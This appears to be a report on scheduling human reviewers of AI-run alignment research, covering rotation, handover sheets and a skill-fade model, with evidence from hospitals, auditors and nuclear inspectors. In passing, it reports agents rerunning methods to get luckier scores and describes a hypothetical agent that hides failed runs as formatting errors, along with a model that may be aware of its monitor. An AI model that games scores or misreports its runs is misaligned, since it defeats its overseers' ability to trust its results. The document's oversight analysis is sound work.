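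A sensible rule for most hands-on work is to let an AI write the code but, when something goes wrong, use it only to answer questions. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search can easily fix a syntax error. They also found no notable difference in quiz scores between people who pasted the assistant's code and those who typed it out, so a ban on pasting would achieve little. Working without AI makes sense for a few days at a time, mainly to find out what the researcher can still do unaided.

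A laboratory would have to check that people follow such a rule. In the first pilot for the trial, 35% of the participants who were told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about a quarter did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check compliance from screen recordings. Research staff have better reasons to cooperate than recruited participants do, but deadlines may still tempt them to use AI.

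### Where agents have the advantage

Some experimental work is a poor choice for a hands-on period because agents already do it well. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) tested agents on ten known problems in language models, including deception, susceptibility to jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

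The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, if a model started at 0.577 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, a method that raised it to 0.80 would score 53%. The agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if there is no improvement on any one of the benchmarks.

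For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in conversations with an automated auditor. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

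For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. All had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They could use AI to search for papers and write up an idea, but the concept had to be their own. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

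Chen and colleagues caution that this was not a direct comparison. The agents could learn from every failed attempt, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw it run. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. In the deception results, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure. They differed mainly in the refinements, which illustrates how much iteration matters. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

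Chen and colleagues read the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. On that view, a researcher should spend her hands-on period checking whether a benchmark's score measures the right thing, which would teach her more than trying to beat agents at raising it. Before accepting a benchmark, they manually inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. Doing the same would give her good practice in reading raw outputs.

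Their own study is worth the same kind of scrutiny. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but an appendix shows that instruction-following scores fell under all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the capability check because the test sets were small and only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points would reliably fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

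### Six weeks with one result

Reproducing an agent's result is good work for a hands-on period because it gives the researcher practice and provides a check the laboratory may need anyway. The agents in Anthropic's study had to describe every method in a short paper before training began, and a monitoring system rejected any paper that left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. These papers contain no results, so a researcher can work from one without knowing what score to expect.

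One published example, in abridged form, describes a method for reducing sycophancy. It asks a small model a question, records the answer and adds a challenge such as "Are you sure?" It then gets the model to produce two continuations, one that sticks to the answer and one that gives in, and trains it to prefer the first. The abridged description doesn't mention checking whether the original answer was right. If the agent never checked, the method might teach the model to defend its mistakes. Nobody has reported this failure, but a reviewer should suspect it, and she could test it like this:

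| Weeks | Work | AI help | Output expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Rebuild the method from the description and train the model with three random seeds | Questions only | A working reproduction with its scores, a list of the details she had to guess, and a written prediction of where the method will fail |
| 3–4 | Look for the failure, using questions that the model first gets wrong and a user who supplies the right answer | Questions only | The simplest demonstration of the failure, a control, and notes on 50 transcripts she has read |
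| 5–6 | Add training examples in which the model should accept a correction, and test whether it can learn both lessons | AI writes the code | The result of the extension, and a two-page judgement on whether to accept, narrow or reject the original claim |

A colleague keeps the agent's score from her until the end of the second week. If her own score is much lower, she has to work out whether she made a mistake, the description was incomplete or the agent was lucky. Luck is a realistic possibility. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score.

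The control in the third and fourth weeks matters because a model that rejects corrections may have learned to ignore any second message from the user. She can test this by following the model's answer with a harmless request, such as asking for the same answer in one sentence. If the model ignores that too, its problem isn't specific to factual corrections.

The method may also pass every test she runs. Her output for the fourth week is then a list of the tests and what each would have shown if the method had been faulty. Her manager should treat this as an equally good result. If only finding a fault counts as success, she will learn to exaggerate small faults, which is a bad habit in a reviewer.

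Six weeks is realistic because the starting question is ready-made and each training run takes about half an hour. An eight-week period then leaves two weeks for catching up on tools and for failures that take longer than expected to diagnose. But the project gives her little practice at choosing a question from scratch, so she should choose her own in her next hands-on period.

### Whether slow work is wasted

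One objection is that an agent could do most of this faster and far more cheaply. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour and estimated that running an agent costs roughly $4 an hour. At those rates, six weeks of a researcher's time (240 hours) costs $36,000, while five agents could work the same number of hours in 48 hours for $960, plus the cost of processors. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have become much better at reproducing published research over the past two years, so the first fortnight's work is especially easy to automate.

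The usual reply is that the laboratory is paying partly for the researcher's judgement. Even if it doesn't need a second copy of the result, it needs someone who will notice the next time an agent claims to have fixed sycophancy but has actually trained the model to be stubborn. The extension may also be useful in itself, but that alone would rarely justify the cost.

This reply is plausible, but people could use it to defend almost any slow work. It holds only if the researcher becomes a better reviewer than she would have by spending the same six weeks on something else. The studies above do not test this. Shen and Tamkin measured what people learned about a new library, and Kirgis and colleagues did not compare their reviewers with others who lacked hands-on experience.

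A fair test would randomly assign reviewers either to reproduce results themselves or to spend the same time reviewing agents' reproductions of those results. Both groups would then review new reports containing planted faults, without AI help. The laboratory should score how many faults they find and whether they rank the fatal fault above the minor ones, because the AI reviews fell short on ranking. It should repeat the test at the end of the next oversight period. If the hands-on group does no better, or its advantage has disappeared by then, the objection is right and agents should do the reproductions. The case for hands-on work also weakens if AI reviewers learn to rank faults as well as the best people do and the laboratory has good reason to trust them.

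One laboratory probably can't settle the question alone. With ten people in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, nearly twice the size of the one in the coding trial. Several laboratories could use the same reports and planted faults, then pool their results.

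## Planning changeovers and limiting what they cost

When a researcher leaves review for a hands-on period, a colleague takes over her unfinished projects. The colleague has the agents' code, transcripts and drafts, but lacks some of what the first researcher knew about them. NSF's auditors complained about turnover among grant reviewers but did not measure its effect on the reviews. Hospitals provide better evidence on the effects of handovers, because many of their doctors change over on a schedule and researchers can count the deaths that follow.

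### What the logs leave out

AI-run research usually leaves a fuller record than work on a hospital ward does. A successor can look up which scoring rule a project used in March, but will find it harder to learn why the project is set up the way it is and what the last reviewer thought of it.

Suppose a reviewer has spent four months overseeing a project on whether a model hides its plans from a monitoring system. In the second month she told the agent running the experiments to drop an alternative monitor because the monitor's scores changed with the wording of the prompt. She has learned that this agent tends to discard failed conversations as "formatting errors", so she always compares the number of conversations it ran with the number it scored. She also distrusts the main result because the model seemed to know about the monitor in one transcript, but she has not had time to look for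 other cases.

A changeover can lose all of this. The log contains her instruction to drop the monitor but perhaps not the reason, so her successor may approve the same dead end when the agent proposes it again. She compares the two counts out of habit and may not think to mention it. Her doubt about the main result is the easiest to lose, because she may feel it is unfair to write down an unproved suspicion, and her successor will find nothing wrong with the agent's report. Losing it is also likely to do the most harm, because a false result could then pass as a checked one.

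An agent can save time by drafting the project's history from its logs, but it should not be the only author. If the agent misread a result when it wrote the report, it will probably repeat the mistake in the history.

### Deaths around the end of a rotation

Junior doctors in American teaching hospitals move between wards on a fixed schedule, often at the end of the month, and leave their patients to the next team. *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients* (Denson, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) examined 230,701 discharges from ten hospitals for US military veterans between 2008 and 2014. It counted patients as exposed to a changeover if they arrived before it and died or went home within seven days after it. About 64,000 stays, or 28%, met that definition. In some, only the intern (a first-year trainee doctor) changed, in others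 only the more senior resident, and in about 11,500 both did.

After adjustment for age, other illnesses, length of stay and several other factors, patients were more likely to die in hospital if their intern had changed, whether or not their resident had changed too. A change of resident alone made no significant difference to deaths in hospital, but deaths within 30 and 90 days were higher after every kind of changeover. The increase in hospital deaths after a change of intern was larger after 2011, when new rules limited trainees' working hours.

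These comparisons have a serious flaw. A patient who stays for two weeks is much more likely to be in the hospital on changeover day than one who stays for two days, and people who stay longer tend to be sicker. Adjusting for length of stay only partly corrects for this. An editorial published with the paper raised this objection, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet (2017), a US government patient-safety service.

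Denson and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison between patients who arrived in the two days before a changeover and patients who arrived on the same days of the week two weeks later. Both groups should contain a similar mix of long and short stays. They found no significant difference in deaths. The stricter analysis used fewer patients, so it could have missed a small effect, but it is the fairer test, and it suggests that the first result came largely from differences between the patients.

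Farid, Tsugawa and Jena (2021), in *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality*, used a similar idea on a larger scale. Hospitalists usually work for several days in a row and then hand their patients to a colleague. Patients who arrive a day or two before the end of such a block are therefore more likely to change doctors than those who arrive six or seven days before it. The study compared these two groups within the same hospitals, using 597,288 stays by patients on Medicare between 2011 and 2016. It adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and reason for admission:

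| Patients | Died within 30 days, handover likely | Died within 30 days, handover unlikely | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6% | 10.6% | −0.03 (−0.18 to 0.12) |
| Quarter at lowest risk | 1.4% | 1.5% | −0.15 (−0.28 to −0.02) |
| Quarter at highest risk | 27.8% | 26.8% | 0.95 (0.51 to 1.40) |

Handovers seem safe for most patients but may cause the deaths of about one in a hundred of the sickest. Farid and colleagues planned the comparison by severity in advance but called it exploratory, and want other researchers to confirm the result. They found nearly the same difference in hospitals without trainees, so inexperience does not explain it. The difference also remained after they adjusted for how many days the doctor had already worked, which they used as a measure of fatigue.

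An actual handover could do more harm than the table suggests. Billing records did not show handovers directly, and patients in the "likely" group were only 64% more likely than those in the other group to have had two hospitalists. Many patients in the "likely" group therefore kept their doctor and some in the other group lost theirs, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

Most of the extra deaths were among very sick patients who arrived the day before their doctor's last day. Their mortality was 28.5%, compared with 27.2% for those who arrived one day earlier and 27.1% for those who arrived six days before the end. One explanation is that a doctor with one day left has too little time to get to know a complicated patient, and so has little to pass on. Farid and colleagues suggest that hospitals might send the sickest patients to doctors just starting a block, if further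 research supports the finding. A laboratory can apply the same idea with little effort by giving no new high-stakes project to a reviewer in the last two weeks of her oversight period.

Most research projects can wait a few days while a new reviewer catches up. But a reviewer may have followed a project for months, while a hospitalist has known a patient for less than a week, so handing over a project can lose more knowledge than handing over a patient.

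### Supervising in shorter blocks

Shorter oversight periods mean more changeovers, but they may leave reviewers less exhausted. Lucas and colleagues tested this trade-off among senior doctors who supervised trainees at Cook County Hospital in Chicago. Like reviewers of AI-run research, these doctors had to judge work done mostly by others.

The hospital's usual supervising block was four weeks, but many doctors wanted two. The researchers randomly assigned 62 doctors to different sequences of two-week and four-week blocks, so that each doctor worked both lengths and their results could be compared across the two. A trial that gave some doctors only the unpopular four-week blocks would have been difficult to run.

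The main outcome was unplanned readmission to hospital within 30 days. Across 11,405 stays, two-week blocks did not raise the odds of this by more than 10%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Patients' length of stay did not differ significantly. Doctors reported burnout after 16% of two-week blocks and 35% of four-week blocks. But in 1,180 surveys, trainees tended to rate supervisors lower after two-week blocks, and the difference in overall scores was statistically significant among medical students. Trainees' ratings of how well supervisors could evaluate them contributed most to this result.

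That last rating is the most worrying for a laboratory, because a reviewer needs time to learn what a particular agent does badly, just as a supervisor does with a trainee. However, the trainees gave only their impressions, and nobody tested whether the supervisors' judgements had become less accurate. The doctors also knew which block they were working when they reported burnout, and many had asked for shorter blocks beforehand.

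The reassuring result for patients also has limits. Only about 10% of patients in a four-week period were in hospital when the supervisors changed at two weeks, and the trainees who looked after them stayed on. The trial therefore supports changing the supervisor while the people who know the details remain. In AI-run research, a second human reviewer can fill the trainees' role, but an agent that stays on the project can't, because it is itself under review.

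The hospital adopted two-week blocks after the trial. This evidence doesn't justify using them for reviewers at a laboratory, because laboratory projects last far longer than hospital stays. But if handovers are good enough, a laboratory can reasonably treat the burnout result as a reason to prefer three-month oversight periods to six-month ones.

### The value of having worked together

A changeover also separates people who have learned to work together. Chen (2020), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, estimated how much that familiarity helps heart patients. She studied bypass operations and a less invasive procedure in which a doctor widens a blocked artery with a balloon and a stent. One doctor performs the procedure, while others care for the patient before and after it. Chen used Medicare records from 2008 to 2016 to count how often these doctors had worked together.

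She compared each operating doctor's results with more familiar and less familiar colleagues, using emergency patients, who rarely choose their doctors. When shared experience was one standard deviation higher, 30-day mortality was 0.6 percentage points lower for stents (10% of average mortality) and 1.0 point lower for bypasses (12%). A second method, which included planned procedures and allowed for lasting differences between individual doctors, gave reductions of 10% and 13%. Patients of familiar teams also used fewer medical resources, so their lower mortality was not simply the result of more treatment.

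Chen also interviewed nine doctors about how this might work. Some ward doctors said they knew better which drugs a familiar surgeon preferred and when to let the patient out of bed. The surgeons said familiar colleagues told them about complications sooner, instead of leaving them to discover the problem days later. A reviewer also needs early warning of problems from the colleagues who run experiments alongside her.

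Individual experience only partly replaced familiarity with colleagues. In stent procedures, the operating doctor would have needed four standard deviations more experience than average to cancel out the benefit of shared experience. Even very senior reviewers may therefore need time to settle in with new colleagues.

The estimate can't be used to calculate how much is lost in one changeover, because it is for a standard deviation of shared experience, not a number of weeks, and Chen did not study planned rotations. It also covers only familiarity between people. A reviewer's familiarity with an agent may be valuable too, but some of it is lost whenever the laboratory installs a new model, whether or not anyone rotates. Her knowledge of her colleagues lasts longer, so it makes sense to put her back with the same people when she returns from a hands-on period, even if the projects are new.

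### Moving people singly or as teams

A laboratory might prefer to move whole teams into and out of review together, to preserve familiarity among colleagues. The US Army has tried rotating both whole units and individuals. In Vietnam it mostly replaced soldiers individually, on one-year tours, so each unit always had some people who knew the area and some who had just arrived. Many officers commanded a unit for only about six months. Critics later blamed the system for weak bonds between soldiers and for sending people home just as they had become useful.

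In 1981 the Army began an experiment called COHORT, which formed companies of new soldiers and kept them together through training and a three-year term. Researchers at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research surveyed the companies and generally found stronger bonds among their soldiers than in units that replaced people one at a time. The Army returned to unit-based staffing in the 2000s.

The surveys measured how soldiers felt about their comrades and leaders. It is largely a matter of professional opinion whether the COHORT companies would have fought better, or whether individual replacement did serious damage in Vietnam, where much else also went wrong. A drawback of COHORT was that the soldiers in a company finished their terms together, and the Army then had to rebuild it. A laboratory that moves a whole review team at once faces a similar problem. It keeps the team's habits, but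 every project loses the people who know its history.

Bonds matter less among reviewers, who spend much of their time reading alone, than among soldiers, who depend on each other for their lives. For reviewers, losing the project's history is probably worse than losing those bonds. The better default is therefore to move people one at a time, with two named reviewers on each important project and at least a month between their changeovers. The reviewer who stays can answer questions immediately, much as the trainees in Chicago kept continuity when their supervisor left. Pairing also preserves some familiarity if the same two people work together again often enough.

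Teams too small to assign two reviewers to every project should assign two to the projects that inform decisions about releasing a system. The Medicare study offers some support for this, since only the sickest patients seemed to suffer from a handover.

### What a newcomer sees

Changeovers may also help catch mistakes. A reviewer who has approved three results from a project has some reason to trust the fourth, but she may also be reluctant to admit that the first was wrong. A new reviewer has no earlier approvals to defend. Farid and colleagues mention this possibility for hospitals, where a second doctor may notice what the first missed. If that happens often, a study could find no overall harm from handovers because the benefits offset the harm.

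The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has relied on this idea for decades. It stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each can stay, partly so that they don't grow too close to the company they inspect. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, told the agency's commissioners that rotation gave it a fresh "set of eyes" and had helped keep inspectors objective. He did not compare what new and long-serving inspectors found.

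In 1983 GAO found that an inspector typically took one to two years to get to know a plant, which is 20% to 40% of a full tour under a five-year limit. Few inspectors stayed the full five years. In November 1997 ordinary resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years, and senior ones for 2.13 years. By GAO's 1983 estimate, many were still learning the plant they were inspecting.

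The agency has changed the limit repeatedly:

| Year | Limit on an inspector's time at one plant | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–80 | 3 years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving house |
| 1984 | None fixed | GAO's warning about lost experience |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look and a wider pool of experienced staff |
| 1998 | Trial of 7 years begins | Savings on relocation |
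| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

The commissioners most recently changed the limit in September 2025, raising it from seven years to ten (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, had supported the change because compulsory moves made posts hard to fill and keep filled. A laboratory can largely ignore that problem, since its staff would not have to move house, but it should take more notice that the limit has depended little on the quality of inspections. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but that assessment will not show whether inspectors overlook more in their ninth year.

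Company auditors also have to rotate. In the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must leave that role after five years and stay off the audit for another five. Studies of how tenure affects audit quality have produced conflicting results. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that Australian partners who had stayed with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a distressed company might not survive. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and no more likely after a long relationship.

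The studies are compatible if new auditors know too little about a client and long-serving ones are too close to it. But Carcello and Nagy studied changes of audit firm, which replace everyone at once. Quality should fall less when only the partner changes, because colleagues and files remain. Companies with something to hide may also be more likely to change auditors, in which case the new auditor would not be to blame for the drop in quality.

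Nuclear inspectors and audit partners serve for years, while a reviewer's oversight period lasts for months. In that time she is unlikely to become as complacent about a project as an auditor does over seven years, so a laboratory should not count on a large gain from replacing her. The time lost to learning is more certain. If her replacement needs two weeks to understand the projects, that takes up 15% of a three-month oversight period, but only 8% of a six-month one.

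A fresh look also requires someone who is new to the project. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a complaint about an inspector who had finished a tour at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its operator, and then become resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The investigators found no breach of policy, but they found the guidance inconsistent. The agency had begun to allow repeat tours at one plant, even without a break, while keeping the seven-year limit then in force. If a laboratory already tracks each person's past work to avoid conflicts of interest, it can use the same record to check who counts as a fresh reviewer.

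### The handover sheet

Hospitals have developed I-PASS, a standard way to hand over patients. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back, which gives both doctors a chance to notice a misunderstanding.

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced the I-PASS handoff format among trainee doctors in the children's wards of nine hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. The study had no comparison group over the same period, so other improvements may have contributed. The hospitals also adopted training and supervised practice, so a laboratory that copies only the format should expect less improvement.

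The trial concerned handovers between shifts. AHRQ PSNet notes that no equivalent standard existed for the end of a rotation, and that the editorial on Denson's study called for one. The sheet below adapts the same five elements for a research reviewer, using the invented monitoring project:

| Element | What the sheet should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What decision depends on the project, when, and whether she would approve the result today | Release decision on 14 March; I would not yet approve the main claim |
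| Summary | The question, the current claim, and which approaches she dropped and why | Dropped the second monitor because its scores changed with the prompt's wording |
| Action list | Each open task, who has it and when it is due | Agent to repeat the test with prompts of equal length by Friday |
| Awareness and contingencies | The agent's recurring faults, her unproved doubts, and what to do if they turn out to be right | Agent hides failed conversations as formatting errors, so compare the counts. In transcript 212 the model may know about the monitor; if others look the same, withdraw the claim |
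| Synthesis | The incoming reviewer's own account of the project and what she would check first | Filled in by the incoming reviewer after they have talked |

For each doubt, she should also note roughly how likely she thinks it is to be right and how long the quickest test would take. Her successor could act on a note such as "Perhaps one in three; half a day to read 50 more transcripts." An unranked list of ten worries would repeat the mistake of the AI reviewing tools described earlier, which buried fatal faults among minor ones. The sheet should start with the doubt that could overturn the result and be no longer than two pages.

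A manager has to make it safe to write down suspicions that may prove wrong, because reviewers will stop recording them if colleagues treat each false alarm as a mistake. Reviewers should also update the sheet every week or two during the oversight period, since anyone who waits until her last afternoon will have forgotten some of what belongs in it.

### Overlap days

A sheet cannot pass on what its author doesn't realise she knows, such as her habit of comparing two counts. A successor is more likely to pick that up by working beside her. No study of research teams says how long the overlap should last. Two days for an ordinary project and a week for one that affects a release decision are reasonable starting points, and the pair can use them like this:

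1. Both reviewers examine the same new output separately, before the incoming one has read the sheet or heard about any doubts. Each lists the faults she finds.
2. They compare lists and go through the sheet together. The incoming reviewer then writes her synthesis, and the outgoing one corrects it.
3. For the rest of the overlap, the incoming reviewer makes the decisions while the outgoing one watches and objects if necessary.

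Holding the sheet back on the first day keeps the newcomer from learning where her predecessor found problems, since she would probably look in the same places. If she finds a fault that her predecessor missed, that is evidence that changing reviewers helps. Faults that only the outgoing reviewer found might have been lost in the changeover.

The outgoing and incoming reviewers' lists also give a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the outgoing reviewer finds 8 faults, the incoming one finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. Together they have found 10, so about two remain. The formula assumes that one reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the other has found it. But some faults are obvious to everyone and others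 are hard for anyone to spot, so the true number missed is probably higher. The estimate is also unstable with lists this short, so a laboratory should combine the results of many changeovers before drawing conclusions.

This kind of handover takes a few days of staff time. Suppose the outgoing reviewer has six live projects, two of them high-stakes. Writing six sheets at an hour each and discussing each for an hour takes 18 hours of the two reviewers' combined time. A day of duplicate review on each high-stakes project adds 16 hours, for a total of 34, or just over four working days. Watching the newcomer make decisions takes additional time. Hospitals don't have time to do this for every patient, but a laboratory that changes reviewers every few months probably does.

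Unlike a doctor who leaves for another hospital, the outgoing reviewer is still in the building and can answer questions. But unlimited questions would leave her too little time for experiments. Half an hour at a fixed time twice a week, for the first two weeks, should cover most of them. If the newcomer still needs answers after that, the missing information belongs in the sheet, so that the next person can use it too.

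Changeovers should also be timed to the state of a project where possible. If an agent is due to deliver its final result three days after the planned date, the outgoing reviewer can stay long enough to judge it. Extensions should be limited to perhaps two weeks, because otherwise the busiest reviewers will keep postponing their move.

### Gaps between reviewers

A changeover does the most obvious damage when nobody has taken over. The NRC divides the number of days a plant has no permanent inspector by the number of days it is fully staffed, and temporary cover does not count as permanent staffing. A laboratory could do the same for each important project, counting as a gap any day on which no reviewer has completed the handover. A project with 6 gap days and 84 covered days would have a gap ratio of about 7%.

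The agency scores continuity separately from objectivity, which it measures by whether inspectors have worked in a range of settings. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reported that seven of the agency's offices at plants fell below 90% staffing that year, although continuity improved. The objectivity score was red, the worst rating, but Aird attributed that to a government shutdown. Separate scores are sensible because a single average could hide that a project has had many new reviewers but none who stayed long enough to understand it.

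## Drawing up a schedule and testing it

Shorter cycles give skills less time to fade but require more changeovers. A simple model can compare these effects on one scale, and a laboratory can then test its chosen schedule on its own reviewers. Nobody has measured the model's inputs for alignment researchers, so it can only illustrate how the choices depend on each other, not predict how good a real reviewer will be.

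### Fading and recovery in one cycle

In a simple model, a reviewer who runs experiments all the time has a skill of 1, and a reviewer with a skill of 0.8 catches 80% as many faults. A reviewer's skill falls during an oversight period towards a floor, f, which is the level she would keep if she never ran another experiment. It recovers towards 1 during a hands-on period. Both changes are fast at first and then slow down. She loses 63% of her skill above the floor in D months of oversight, and closes 63% of the gap between her skill and 1 in R months of experiments.

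*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) uses a similar idea, in which a person's skill at a task drifts towards a default level when she delegates it to AI and improves when she does it herself. It presents its equations as a modelling choice rather than an exact account of how people learn, and the same caution applies here.

In each cycle, oversight lasts A months and experiments last B months. The share of skill above the floor that survives the oversight period is a = e^(−A/D), and the share of the gap that remains after the hands-on period is b = e^(−B/R). If P is her high point, at the start of the oversight period, and T is her low point, at the end of it, then:

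T = f + (P − f)a

P = 1 − (1 − T)b

In a repeating cycle, each hands-on period brings her back to the same P. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

T = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − a) ÷ (1 − ab)

Suppose f is 0.5, D is 12 months and R is one month. These values are guesses. The surgeons' results would fit faster fading, and fighter pilots get about a month to settle into a new squadron. For nine months of oversight and three of experiments, a is 0.472 and b is 0.050, so T = 1 − 0.5 × 0.528 ÷ 0.976 = 0.73, and her high point is 0.99.

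The table compares four schedules that all spend a quarter of the time on experiments. It assumes that each changeover takes one week away from review, slightly more than the four working days of combined staff time needed for the handover described earlier. Each cycle has two changeovers, one out of review and one back into it.

| Months of oversight and of experiments | Low point | Average skill while reviewing | Weeks lost to changeovers per person a year | Full-skill weeks of review a year |
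|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 6 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1 | 28.8 |
| 9 and 3 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 2 | 31.2 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 3 | 31.3 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.845 | 0.89 | 6 | 29.4 |

The last column measures how many faults a reviewer would catch in a year. It starts from the 39 weeks a year that each person spends in review, subtracts the weeks lost to changeovers and multiplies the rest by average skill. The two middle schedules are practically tied on this measure, and the shortest cycle loses more to changeovers than it gains in skill. For someone whose approval can release a system, the low point in skill matters more, because one bad review at the end of an oversight period could do more harm than many good ones can offset. The shortest cycle is clearly best for that person because its low point is the highest.

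However, a month is too short for the eight-week project described earlier. The model doesn't account for this because it counts every day of experiments as equally useful, whether or not the researcher reaches a conclusion. Six months of review and two of experiments is therefore the most practical of the four schedules for most reviewers.

### When a different schedule wins

The choice depends on how fast skill fades and returns, and the evidence on both is poor. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted a related model to declines in four fields and obtained rates of loss that differed by a factor of about 25. Each rate came from a single point in time, so the model was bound to fit. A laboratory should therefore try a wide range of values before it commits to a schedule. These are the full-skill weeks of review a year for four sets of assumptions:

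| Assumption | 18 and 6 | 9 and 3 | 6 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 12 months, R = 1 month | 28.8 | 31.2 | **31.3** | 29.4 |
| Skill fades faster (D = 3) | 22.2 | 24.1 | **24.9** | 24.1 |
| Skill fades more slowly (D = 36) | 33.9 | **34.7** | 34.2 | 31.6 |
| Skill returns more slowly (R = 3) | 27.8 | **28.5** | 28.0 | 25.9 |

The best schedule becomes nine months of review and three months of experiments if skill lasts for years or takes months to recover. R would probably be larger for someone who lets agents do much of her hands-on work. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) assumes, but does not measure, that practice with AI help builds much less skill than unaided practice.

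The time lost in each changeover matters at least as much. With the original values of D and R, the three-month schedule produces the most full-skill weeks if each changeover loses less than about a day and a half. The six-month schedule is best for losses up to about six working days, the nine-month schedule for losses up to three and a half weeks, and the 18-month schedule beyond that. A laboratory should measure this loss first, because it can do so in its first few changeovers, long before it knows how fast skill fades.

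Without rotation, a reviewer's skill in the model would eventually fall to 0.5, but she would review for all 52 weeks, the equivalent of 26 full-skill weeks a year. Every rotation in the first row of the table gives more than that, while those in the second row all give less. When skill fades within three months, reviewers lose most of what they regained soon after they return to reviewing, and the extra faults they catch don't make up for the reviewing time they lost to experiments.

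The floor, f, matters even more. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a reviewer who never rotated would produce 36.4 full-skill weeks, and one on the six-month schedule would produce 33.2. The two are equal when f is about 0.63, so rotation reduces the total amount of effective review if long-serving reviewers still catch more than about 63% as many faults as people fresh from experiments. Rotation could still be worthwhile for the experiments themselves, or because it keeps reviewers' skill from falling as low.

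### A team of sixteen

Suppose a laboratory needs 12 reviewers at work at all times. If everyone spends a quarter of the year on experiments, it needs 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 people, before allowing for changeovers. With changeovers, each person on the six-month schedule reviews for 36 weeks of the year, so the laboratory needs 12 × 52 ÷ 36 = 17.3 people, or 18 in practice. The three-month schedule would require 19. Holidays and illness add to both figures.

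The laboratory needs fewer people if some reviewers never rotate. If four of the 12 are permanent, it needs 11 others to fill the remaining eight places, or 15 people in all before allowing for changeovers. If four reviewers who approve releases instead followed a stricter schedule of three months of review and two of experiments, their low point would rise from 0.79 to 0.88, but they would be available to review only 60% of the time and the team would need a seventeenth member.

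With 16 people on the six-month schedule, the laboratory can form four groups of four. This calendar shows the first member of each group:

| Group | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | May–Jun | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct | Nov–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experiments | Review | Review | Review | Experiments | Review |
| B | Review | Experiments | Review | Review | Review | Experiments |
| C | Review | Review | Experiments | Review | Review | Review |
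| D | Review | Review | Review | Experiments | Review | Review |

The other three members of each group follow at half-month intervals. Once the calendar is running, every half-month one person leaves for experiments and another comes back, so four people are always away and no project loses several reviewers at once. Groups A and B have two hands-on periods in the first year and groups C and D have only one, but after two years everyone has had three.

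Projects that need two reviewers should pair people who hold the same place in groups A and C, or in groups B and D, so that their changeovers are always two months apart. Drawing lots within each pair to decide who moves to experiments first is better than sending whoever has gone longest without running one, because it lets the laboratory test whether the rotation works.

### Planting faults in work sent for review

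*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a log of approved reports looks the same whether the reviewer examined them carefully or rubber-stamped them. Counting the faults she reports doesn't show how careful she was either, because nobody knows how many there were to find. The laboratory can test whether she finds faults by adding one to a finished report and sending the altered copy for review.

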